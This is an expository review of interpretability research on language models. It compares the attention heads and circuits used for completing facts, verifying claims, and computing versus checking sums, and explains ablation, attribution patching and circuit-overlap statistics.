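Dose curves add information because removal tests only one setting. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the responses at three doses and used them to predict the responses at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A component that broke when disturbed would be unlikely to respond so regularly. The counts for GPT-2's suppressing heads show both a regular response and a breakdown, with factual answers becoming more common up to a factor of 10 and almost vanishing at 100. Matching curves across two task formats would be better evidence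 of a shared mechanism than a match at one setting, provided the curves also count answers that fit neither option. For the Pythia recast, the simplest addition would be a curve for random heads from the same three layers.

### What ablation can establish

The main alternative to intervening on a model is probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read information from the model's internal values. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Ablation directly tests whether the model uses it. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend to repeated elements, accuracy on the pattern task fell by 5.5 points. Yet a classifier could still identify the pattern from the outputs of later heads with 100% accuracy, so probing those heads would not have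 revealed the drop.

Self-repair also does not rule out using ablation to find circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers looking for a circuit need to know only which components matter, not exactly how much. A few components are usually far more important than the rest, so they still stand out even if later layers hide a good part of their effect. Ablation is more likely to miss borderline components, or to miss components when it is run on a narrow set of prompts where the repair may be complete.

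Ablation gives its strongest evidence against claims that a head is necessary. If a model still gives the right answer without a head, it didn't need that head, whether or not later layers compensated. But because later layers can compensate, the result doesn't show whether the head contributed when it was present.

Gong and colleagues test for backup heads by measuring the effect of ablating every other head before and after removing the heads in question, and looking for effects that grow. Ranking heads by this growth separated the known IOI backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based only on the intact model scored 0.67. If the model's answer stays the same after a head is removed and no other component becomes more important, the model probably wasn't relying on that head. A test like this could show that a head used in completion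 plays no part in verification, which is a firmer conclusion than equal effects in the two tasks would allow.

### Sorting heads into helpful, harmful and irrelevant

Removing heads one at a time misses their combined effects, and a model with 1,024 heads has far too many combinations to test. Nam and colleagues introduce causal head gating, which adjusts all the heads together. It multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and tunes the gates so that the model predicts the right answers as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.

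A gate can end up near 1 because the model needs the head or because the head makes no difference. To tell these apart, the method tunes the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0.

| Role of the head | Gate under pressure towards 1 | Gate under pressure towards 0 | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | High | High | Worse performance |
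| Harmful | Low | Low | Better performance |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | No change |

Nam and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in mathematics, syntax and common sense. When they ablated heads in order of their scores, performance changed as predicted in the table. But the labels varied greatly between runs. For Llama 3.2 3B on syntax, 67.9% of heads were labeled helpful in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.5% in all ten. The labels were more consistent for mathematics, with 24.6% of heads helpful in every run. A head's role seems to depend on which other heads are active, as it would if the model contained several subnetworks that could each do the task. A single run is therefore not enough to produce a definitive list of important heads.

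In a second version of the method, Nam and colleagues looked for gates that preserve one form of a task and break another. They used six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. The prompt gave ten solved examples in one form, and a written instruction and one example in the other. They tuned the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

Gates tuned to break the ten-example form reduced its accuracy on the new task to zero, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero. For plurals, the two forms separated cleanly only in one direction. Gates meant to preserve the ten-example form lowered its accuracy only from 98% to 92% and reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to zero. Gates tuned to break the ten-example form did so, but they also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

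Two prompts can depend on partly different heads even when the answer to both is the same word. Pruning could also be used to find heads whose removal breaks completion but spares verification, or the reverse. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, though, it identifies which heads matter without explaining what they compute.

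## Circuits traced separately for producing and for judging an answer

Hagström and colleagues reused one set of heads from sentence completion for claim verification, so they couldn't have found a head that matters only for verification. Two later studies search the model separately for each task they compare. One compares doing a sum with checking it, and the other compares two ways of giving a verdict on a text, with a secondary test on facts.

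### Edge attribution patching

Both studies use versions of edge attribution patching, which scores the connections (edges) between a model's components. Each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so researchers can change what one MLP receives from a head while the other components still receive that head's normal output.

The slow way to test an edge is activation patching: give the edge the value it has on another prompt, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so this takes 32,491 runs for each pair of prompts. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. An example from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, shows the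 steps:

1. Choose two prompts with different answers, such as "Tirana, the capital of" (the clean prompt) and "Brasilia, the capital of" (the corrupted one). Choose a measure M, here the logit of "Albania" minus the logit of "Brazil".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record what every component u outputs, zᵤ on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ on the corrupted one.
3. Run a backward pass on the clean prompt. This gives the gradient of M at each component's input, meaning how fast M changes if that input changes slightly.
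4. Score the edge from u to v as (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v).
5. Build a circuit from the edges with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.

To check the circuit, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is (m − b′) / (b − b′), where m is the value of M for the circuit, and b and b′ are its values for the full model on the clean and corrupted prompts. For example, if b = 3, b′ = −3 and m = 2.4, the circuit recovers 90% of the difference between b and b′.

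The scores are based on the assumption that M changes linearly as an edge goes from its clean value to its corrupted value. Syed and colleagues found that the scores correlated weakly with the results of real patching on a code-documentation task (R² = 0.27).

The worst case is a gradient of zero at the clean prompt. Suppose an edge's value x is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and M is 2 − 2x². Patching the edge lowers M by 2, but the slope at x = 0 is zero, so the edge scores zero. Hanna and colleagues instead average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. If x changes linearly with the blend, five blends give slopes of 0, −0.8, −1.6, −2.4 and −3.2, which average to a score of −1.6.

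These errors can distort comparisons of circuits across formats. An edge could matter equally in completion and verification but be left out of one circuit because its gradient is small in that format. Even a highly faithful circuit could omit such an edge, since different sets of edges can perform the same task.

### Computing a sum and checking it

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt gives a word problem and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", which the model should complete with a word like "valid" or "invalid". In half of the prompts, either the sum or the final answer is wrong.

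They traced a circuit for each kind of error in each of eight prompt templates, then looked for edges that recurred across templates. Between 100 and 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the full model's preference between the two verdicts almost exactly. Most of the edges were in the middle layers, at the token where the final answer appears.

Some heads in these layers, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, compare digits. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, head 2 of layer 12 links each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum's result. Its attention is high for both digits if the two numbers agree, but only for the first digit if they differ, since the first digit is always 1 because every result lies between 10 and 19.

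A model that relies on them should miss an error that appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four models did much worse on such prompts:

| Model | Accuracy, error in the sum only | Accuracy, same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

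(Each item is a pair of prompts, and the model has to reject the wrong solution and accept the right one. Qwen2.5 1.5B mostly failed by calling the wrong solutions valid.)

Bertolazzi and colleagues then copied attention patterns from prompts with a mismatch into a few consistency heads. The models detected many more of the repeated errors, so these heads influence the verdict. But the copied patterns were more than three times their normal strength, which may have pushed the heads outside their usual range.

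The models failed to detect these errors even though all four gave the right result every time when the prompt stopped at "5 + 8 =". Bertolazzi and colleagues traced a second set of circuits on these shortened prompts, using a different sum as the corrupted version. The edges of these circuits were mostly in the higher layers. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, those were also the only layers where a linear probe could read the correct result from the residual stream.

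The order of the layers explains why the correct result may not reach the check. The model still computes "13" when it reads the equation in a judging prompt, but the result appears only in the later layers at that token. A head in layer 12 reads what earlier tokens held when they entered layer 12, so it can't use a result that forms around layer 22. The architecture allows a model to check sums in the last few layers, where heads could read the result, but these models apparently learned to check earlier.

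To test this explanation, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the residual stream of Qwen2.5 1.5B from layer 22, at the first digit of the stated result, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on prompts where only the sum was wrong. Qwen2.5 Math and Phi-3 Mini also improved greatly, but Llama improved less.

The gain shows that the judging part of the model can use the correct result if it arrives early enough, but not that the model starts checking the arithmetic. At the first digit of "16", the model is about to predict the second digit, and by layer 22 it has computed that that digit should be 3. Adding this information where the prompt has a 6 could create a mismatch with the 6 in the final answer, which the consistency heads would detect.

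For these sums, producing and judging an answer seem to rely on different components. This conclusion rests mainly on which layers the circuits' edges are in. A more direct test would be to keep only the computing circuit and check whether the model can still judge solutions, then keep only the judging circuit and check whether it can still compute the sums.

### Rating a text and classifying it

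In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) investigated why models that grade text contradict themselves when the form of the grade changes. Gemma 3 12B, for example, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. They mainly compared two judging formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as "Yes" or "No". The model does not have to produce the content it judges in either format.

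The study covered five models and five tasks. The task closest to claim verification is MNLI, where the model judges whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The study traced separate circuits for producing and judging an answer on the same texts, using a version of edge attribution patching that also scores edges between different token positions.

Both circuits share a part that Feldhus and colleagues call the Latent Evaluator. They propose that it forms the judgement and that separate branches, mostly heads in late layers, turn the judgement into a number or a label. In 21 of 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 edges of the rating circuit recovered nearly all of the rating difference between a good and a bad text.

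To test whether the core carries the judgement across formats, they recorded its activity while the model rated a text highly. They then inserted this activity into a classification prompt whose normal answer was negative. If the classification branch can read the core's judgement, the verdict should become positive. These are the shares of verdicts that flipped on MNLI and on STS-B, the sentence-similarity task:

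| Model | MNLI | STS-B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | no result |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.7% | 96.8% |

Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output branches. They argue that the inserted signal spreads across MNLI's three possible labels without making any one the top prediction. But this doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 7B flipped almost every MNLI verdict, or why Qwen2.5 14B flipped so few verdicts on STS-B, which has only two labels.

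Even a successful flip has more than one explanation. In Gemma 3 12B, the core includes early MLPs that encode the input text. Inserting their activity might transfer information about the good text's content, and the rest of the model could then compute the judgment from that information.

A second experiment gives a reason to doubt that the core encodes judgements in the same way in both formats. Feldhus and colleagues calculated the average difference in the core's activity between good and bad texts, then added twice this difference while the model rated sentence pairs in STS-B. In one version the difference came from rating prompts for another task. In the other it came from yes/no prompts for STS-B itself. The average ratings were:

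| Model | Normal | Difference from another task's ratings | Difference from STS-B yes/no prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.86 | 4.95 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.04 | 4.97 | 3.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.40 | 4.72 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.94 | 4.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.71 | 4.66 | 3.70 |

A signal from a different task raised the ratings to nearly 5, while a signal from the same task in a different format did little or lowered them. Feldhus and colleagues again attribute the second result to the output branch, which they say can't turn a yes/no judgement into a rating. Yet the same rating branch responded strongly to the signal from the other task. A simpler explanation is that the shared components represent a good text differently in the two formats. In that case, the formats share components but not a computation, at least in the part this experiment changes.

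Transplants in the opposite direction, from classification into rating prompts, also usually had little effect. In 22 of 24 combinations, they raised the predicted rating to 4 or 5 on fewer than 7% of pairs. The near-perfect flips in Qwen2.5 7B are therefore good evidence that one model can use the core's activity across formats in one direction, but weak evidence that models in general can.

### Facts without the shared core

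Feldhus and colleagues also checked whether the core handles factual knowledge, which is their closest evidence on completion and claim verification. They set the outputs of the core's components to zero and tested the model on two datasets. On PopQA, the model completed 300 sentences such as "The capital of X is". On CREAK, it judged whether claims were true or false without being given evidence. As a control, they removed three random sets of components, matched to the core in size and type, and averaged the results.

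| Model | Components removed | PopQA: normal → core removed (random) | CREAK: normal → core removed (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 44.7% → 4.7% (3.4%) | 81.5% → 84.0% (48.0%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 MLPs | 62.7% → 5.7% (11.5%) | 78.5% → 47.5% (48.7%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 60.3% → 49.7% (62.9%) | 80.5% → 79.5% (76.8%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 MLPs | 62.3% → 54.0% (53.9%) | 87.0% → 81.0% (74.8%) |
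| Gemma 3 27B | 3 MLPs | 59.3% → 46.3% (62.3%) | 82.5% → 82.5% (81.0%) |

In Qwen2.5 7B, removing the ten-component core almost eliminated correct completions but didn't harm claim verification. Verification evidently doesn't need these components, even though removing ten random ones reduced it to chance.

Both Gemma models show a milder version of this pattern. Their sentence completion rates were 13 and 16 percentage points lower with the core removed than with random components removed, while their accuracy on claims hardly changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, both abilities collapsed, about as much as under random removal. The two drops in Qwen2.5 14B are hard to interpret because results varied widely across its random sets, with standard deviations of 17 and 14 points.

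In three of the five models, one intervention damaged completion and spared verification, the opposite of what Hagström and colleagues reported for Pythia. Oddly, components selected for their role in judging mattered more for completing sentences than for judging claims. Feldhus and colleagues regard CREAK as mainly a test of retrieval, with little judgement of quality, yet the circuit they traced for it in Gemma 3 12B included most of the core. A component can apparently belong to the traced circuit without being necessary for the task.

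They conclude that recall doesn't pass through the core in the Qwen and Llama models, because removing the core did no more damage than removing random components. This comparison can't support the conclusion for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, because removing random components already brought completion down to 3.4% and 11.5%, which left little or no room for removing the core to do more damage.

The comparison is also limited because PopQA and CREAK contain different facts, rather than the same facts in two formats. Guessing scores about 50% on CREAK and almost zero on PopQA, so a model with weakened recall could fail to name a capital and still correctly label a claim about it as false.

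### Recognising a fact without being able to produce it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that such a state is common. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. The models never saw a question during training. At intervals, the researchers asked the models to name the cure, to accept the right one and to reject a wrong one. Three patterns recurred:

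- The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. In most of them the gap closed with more training.
- When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answer collapsed, while verification declined slowly and levelled off.
- When new training text replaced an answer with another, the models switched to producing the new answer but often accepted both answers as correct.

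Large commercial models behave similarly on real facts they have seen less often. When asked for the score of an NBA game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 got it right about 50% of the time. When asked to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If these judgments are independent, then given a right and a wrong score for the same game, it would accept the right one and reject the wrong one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88).

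These results show that producing and verifying a fact are different abilities, but they don't show that the model uses different components for them. A single store of facts could produce all three patterns. Suppose each answer has a strength in memory. The model produces the strongest answer, but only if that answer is stronger than a vague phrase with strength 5. It accepts any claim whose answer has a strength above 3.

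| Stage | Original answer | New answer | Model produces | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early training | 4 | 0 | Vague phrase | Original |
| Full training | 9 | 0 | Original | Original |
| After unrelated training | 4 | 0 | Vague phrase | Original |
| After an update | 4 | 9 | New | Both |

The same explanation could account for how Qwen2.5 7B behaves without its core. If removing the core weakened every memory from 9 to 4, the model would stop completing sentences but still judge claims correctly, even though both tasks draw on the same memory.

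An intervention that damaged verification but spared completion would be harder to explain this way. Feldhus and colleagues found something close to this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When they removed only the core's three heads from Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell by 14 to 18 points on three MMLU subjects. Removing three random heads had almost no effect. Completion on PopQA stayed at 60%, and accuracy on CREAK fell by only 2.5 points. The three heads are important for picking among listed answers but not for completing sentences, although the exam questions are also about different facts.

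With the updated facts, the models produced the right answer but still accepted a wrong one, as Pythia seemed to do with the Danish Outdoor Council. The comparison is loose because Davidson and colleagues let the models reason before answering, while Pythia had to judge the claim in the next token. The models that reasoned may sometimes have recalled the answer before judging a claim.

### From sums to stored facts

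The models in the arithmetic study could produce right answers that they failed to use when judging. This is the reverse of the gap in *The Future of Facts*, where models could judge answers that they couldn't produce. Davidson and colleagues treat factual and computational gaps as separate phenomena, partly because researchers can trace a fact to particular training sentences, while the ability to calculate draws on many scattered examples.

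The two kinds of answer also form at different depths. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked groups of layers to see where models recall facts. In most GPT-style models and in Llama 3.1 8B, recall depended mainly on early MLP layers, but in Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models, it depended on early attention layers. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B does sums mostly in its higher layers.

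The model may therefore compute a sum too late for a check in the middle layers to use it, while it could recall a stored fact in time. This would help explain how the models that Feldhus and colleagues tested judged about 80% of CREAK claims correctly without being given evidence. But it is only a possibility, since early recall gives the model information about the subject, and the model may still need later layers to pick out the relevant fact.

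*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that results on arithmetic apply to facts. Disabling circuits associated with recall reduced accuracy on factual questions without affecting reasoning puzzles, while disabling the reasoning circuits reduced accuracy only on the puzzles. This is thin evidence about arithmetic in particular, because there were only 30 questions of each kind and the reasoning questions were mostly linguistic puzzles.

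The consistency heads may be more relevant to claim verification than where the model computes the sums. A prompt that states "16" in two places resembles a claim that Geoffrey Hinton works for the BBC paired with evidence that repeats it. In both cases, a model that only compares the two statements will find a match, whether or not it has worked out or recalled the right answer. If Pythia compares statements this way, the heads responsible could be missing from any list researchers compile from sentence completion, where there is no second statement to check.

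## How many components the formats share

One way to test whether two formats use the same components is to list the important components for each format and count how many appear on both lists. The closest published counts compare sums in digits with sums in words, instructions with worked examples, or several versions of one task. None of them compares completing a fact with verifying it. The overlaps they report range from 7% to 73%, and are easy to misread without knowing how much two unrelated lists would share.

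### What two random lists would share

The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of components on both lists by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. But two lists that each contain a random fraction p of a model's N components will also share a few.

1. Each list has pN components.
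2. Each component on the first list has a probability p of also being on the second, so the lists share about p × pN = p²N.
3. The number on at least one list is pN + pN − p²N = (2p − p²)N.
4. Dividing the second result by the third gives p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

If each list holds 1% of the model, chance overlap is 0.01 / 1.99, or about 0.005. In a model with 100,000 units, each list would have 1,000 and they would share about 10. Chance overlap rises quickly with the length of the lists:

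| Share of the model on each list | Jaccard overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.3 is far above chance when each list contains 1% of a model's components, but slightly below chance when each contains half of them.

When two lists of equal length share only some of their items, their Jaccard overlap J is also lower than the fraction of each list that is shared. That fraction is 2J / (1 + J), so an overlap of 0.5 means that two-thirds of each list is also on the other.

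### Sums in digits and in words

Language models are much better at "44 + 22 =" than at "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examined whether this is related to which components the models use. They took 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and traced circuits for 2,000 sums in digits, English, Spanish and Italian.

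They paired each sum with a version that swaps plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22, and recorded the model's own answer to both. They didn't use the correct answers because the models get most sums written in words wrong, so the search would have found units that could produce the right answer rather than the units the model relies on. They then used attribution patching, which scores units much as edge attribution patching scores connections, to estimate how much each MLP unit at the last token contributes to the model giving the first answer rather than the second. The top 1% of units formed the circuit for that format.

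| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with the digit circuit | Rough share of each circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

When each list contains 1% of the units, chance overlap is about 0.005. The English figure is nearly 30 times that and the Italian figure about 14 times, so the formats clearly share units. Even so, about three-quarters of the units in the English circuit are missing from the digit circuit. To judge whether 0.145 is high, we would need the overlap between circuits from two halves of the digit sums, and the overlap between the digit circuit and one for an unrelated task. De Varda and colleagues report neither. If a circuit for naming capital cities also had an overlap of 0.14 with the digit circuit, the English figure would not be evidence of shared units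 specific to arithmetic.

Their evidence that overlap predicts accuracy doesn't depend on those baselines. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit did better at English sums (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker for Spanish (0.58) and not significant for Italian. With only 13 models, some other property of the stronger ones could explain the correlation. But within 12 of the 13 models, English sums that relied more on the digit circuit were also more often right. The model almost always got a sum wrong when it barely used that circuit, and heavy use made a right answer more likely but far from certain.

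The result also held without gradient estimates. When the researchers copied the circuit's activity from the original sum into the swapped one, the size of the effect predicted which sums the model got right much better than the same test on random units from the same layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted accuracy about as well as the circuit did in English and better in the other two languages.

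Low overlap can also mean that a model is failing at one format, not that it has a second way of succeeding. The typical model gets 93% of Italian sums wrong, so its Italian circuit mostly reflects how it produces wrong answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a digit circuit traced only on sums the model got wrong was almost useless for predicting its accuracy on sums written in words. The same problem could arise when comparing completion and verification in Pythia. With the three-example prompt, Pythia made little net use of the evidence on CounterFact, so a circuit for its verdicts might differ from its completion circuit only because it was judging claims badly.

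The study counts MLP units, not attention heads, and only at the last token. Some of those units probably help choose the first token of the answer. That token could differ between digits and words, as it does between "Google" and "False", so part of the difference between circuits may come from the output rather than from the calculation.

### Instructions and examples

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They compared prompts that describe a task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They looked for "lexical task heads", whose output describes the task instead of giving the answer.

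To find them, they used the logit lens to turn each head's output into words. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the top word for head 25 of layer 16 is "cities" on both of these prompts. The example prompt never mentions cities, so the head isn't just copying a word from the prompt. On prompts about who makes a product, the same head's top word is "companies".

A head counts for a prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a list for that task, such as "city" or "capital". It counts for a format if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts. Using only prompts that the model answered correctly, Yang and colleagues found that the two formats shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. (If 73% is the share of each list, the Jaccard overlap is about 0.57.)

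They also compared the heads across tasks, which the arithmetic study didn't do. Similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated ones often had different heads. That makes the 73% more informative, although the definition itself lowers the overlap between unrelated tasks. A head counts for translation only if it writes something like "French", and for capitals only if it writes something like "city". A head that does the same general job in both tasks but writes a recognisable word in only one would not count as shared.

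Earlier research studied heads that write function vectors, which are summaries of a task that can trigger the task in another prompt. Yang and colleagues note that these heads are mostly different for the same two formats, instructions and examples. This fits the gating experiments by Nam and colleagues, which could break one form of a task and leave the other partly working. Two formats can therefore share most heads of one kind but few of another.

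In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues compared the circuits that CodeLlama 13B, a model for writing code, uses to evaluate Boolean expressions when prompted with instructions and when prompted with examples. Their method learns which connections to keep instead of scoring them one at a time. Each circuit left out more than 99.96% of the model's connections, yet the two overlapped substantially. Chance overlap at that size is below 0.0002, so chance can't explain the result, but the model might use the shared connections for almost any prompt.

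A list of heads also doesn't show how strongly the model uses them. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and more strongly, than prompts that led to errors. One failed prompt read "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", apparently because North Korea could be either the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile or its country. Ambiguous prompts like this one weakened the heads for naming a producer and strengthened those for naming a country. Two formats could likewise have identical lists even if the model barely uses those heads in one of them.

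### Carrying a circuit to another version of the task

Overlap matters less if a circuit traced in one format also works in the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested this with 32 versions of four tasks in three models. One version of the IOI task replaces the names with letters, as in "Person X". The researchers traced a circuit for each version from the top 5% of connections, then compared 136 pairs of versions that differed in only one respect.

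Average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what had changed. Random sets of connections overlapped by 0.026, as the formula predicts. The researchers also traced circuits on two separate halves of the prompts for a single version, and these overlapped by only 0.58. An overlap of 0.55 between two versions is therefore close to the most this method could be expected to find.

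They next ran each circuit on the other version's prompts and compared its faithfulness with that of the circuit traced on those prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if faithfulness dropped by more than they would expect from the choice of test prompts alone.

| Where the circuits worked | Pairs of versions | Median Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| In both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| In one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
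| In neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap barely distinguished the first two groups. For example, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" had an overlap of 0.35, among the lowest in the study. Yet the circuit for the bare sum had a faithfulness of 1.00 on the worded question, compared with 0.97 for the worded question's own circuit. On the bare sum, the worded question's circuit scored 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the bare sum's own circuit. From the overlap alone, one might have concluded that the model adds differently in the two formats.

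Low overlap is weak evidence of a different mechanism, because two almost entirely separate sets of connections can each do the IOI task. In the seven pairs that failed both ways, the transferred circuits still had a faithfulness between 0.39 and 0.96, so "failed" doesn't mean that a circuit stopped working.

In most pairs, one circuit worked on the other's questions but not the reverse. In one task, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the last box, where that box's own circuit reached 0.93. But the circuit for the last box worked very well on questions about the first. One circuit may contain all the components of the other, plus some extra ones. The same could happen with facts. If Pythia verifies a claim by recalling the answer and then comparing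 it with the claim, its verification circuit might also complete sentences, while its completion circuit would lack the comparison. The formats would then look the same or different depending on which circuit was tested on the other format.

A single circuit traced on a mixture of completion and verification could work well for both and still be two mechanisms side by side. The researchers tested mixed tracing on addition and the box task in Llama. The circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, worse than no circuit at all, and the box circuit reached only 0.12 on addition. A circuit traced on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Only 28% of its connections were in both separate circuits, and nearly all the rest were in just one of them.

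### Unrelated tasks can share most of their components

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes a comparison that most counts of shared components across formats lack. It traced circuits in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each example, the researchers selected the top 10% of components, which were whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of its examples.

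Circuits found with integrated gradients, Hanna and colleagues' version of attribution patching, overlapped by 0.56 on average between different tasks. In the two Gemma 2 models, every pair of tasks overlapped by at least 0.62. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification (IOI) were identical, although the tasks have little in common: one involves evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", and the other involves working out, for example, who received a drink.

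All these pairs overlap far more than the roughly 0.05 expected by chance for lists of 10% of components, but that figure assumes that every component is equally likely to make the list. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and the circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. A circuit for one example has about 24 components. If two such circuits contained only MLP blocks, they would have to share at least 22 of the 26, giving an overlap of at least 0.85 even if the blocks were chosen at random.

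The researchers then removed the circuits to test whether they were specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits did matter for accuracy, since removing random components of the same types usually lowered it less, but they weren't specific to individual tasks.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent about three-quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task was. The model seems to need these 17 components for most prompts. The core that Feldhus and colleagues found in both rating and classification circuits also consists mostly of MLPs, so some of it may be general-purpose too.

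The answer format may also increase overlap. With a second search method, relevance patching, the circuits for the colour question and the science questions overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86. The paper notes that these tasks are all multiple-choice. If the shared format explains the overlap, a circuit for verifying facts might overlap more with a circuit for judging grammar as correct or incorrect than with one for completing the same facts.

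### The unit, the cut-off and the search method

Counting individual neurons instead of whole MLP blocks nearly reverses the result and clearly separates the tasks. Apart from the two sets of science questions, no two tasks' neuron circuits overlapped by more than 0.19 in any model. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons did.

But the neurons also vary between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred on at least half of the examples typically made up only 3.9% of the circuit for a single example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. A low neuron overlap between completion and verification could therefore reflect ordinary variation between prompts. Comparing whole components has the opposite problem, because it tends to make different tasks look alike.

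The cut-off can also change which tasks seem related. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, searched a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the heads needed in three yes/no tasks: judging grammar, checking equations and checking word problems. Grammar and equations shared many weakly important heads, while equations and word problems shared more of the consistently important ones. A loose cut-off would therefore highlight the first overlap, and a strict one would highlight the second. Their search measured how well a simple classifier could separate right from wrong examples using the model's final layer, so it doesn't show that the model used these heads to answer.

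In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the average overlap between tasks with relevance patching was about 0.38 for components that recurred on half of the examples, but almost zero for components that appeared on every example. With integrated gradients, the overlap depended much less on how often components had to recur.

The two search methods also found different circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task in the same model. These circuits overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between two different tasks under integrated gradients. Differences between a published completion circuit and a verification circuit from another paper could therefore come more from the search methods than from the formats.

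| What differs between the two circuits | What the researchers counted | Jaccard overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits or English words | MLP units, top 1% | 0.145 | 0.005 |
| Version of the task | Connections, top 5% | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.026 |
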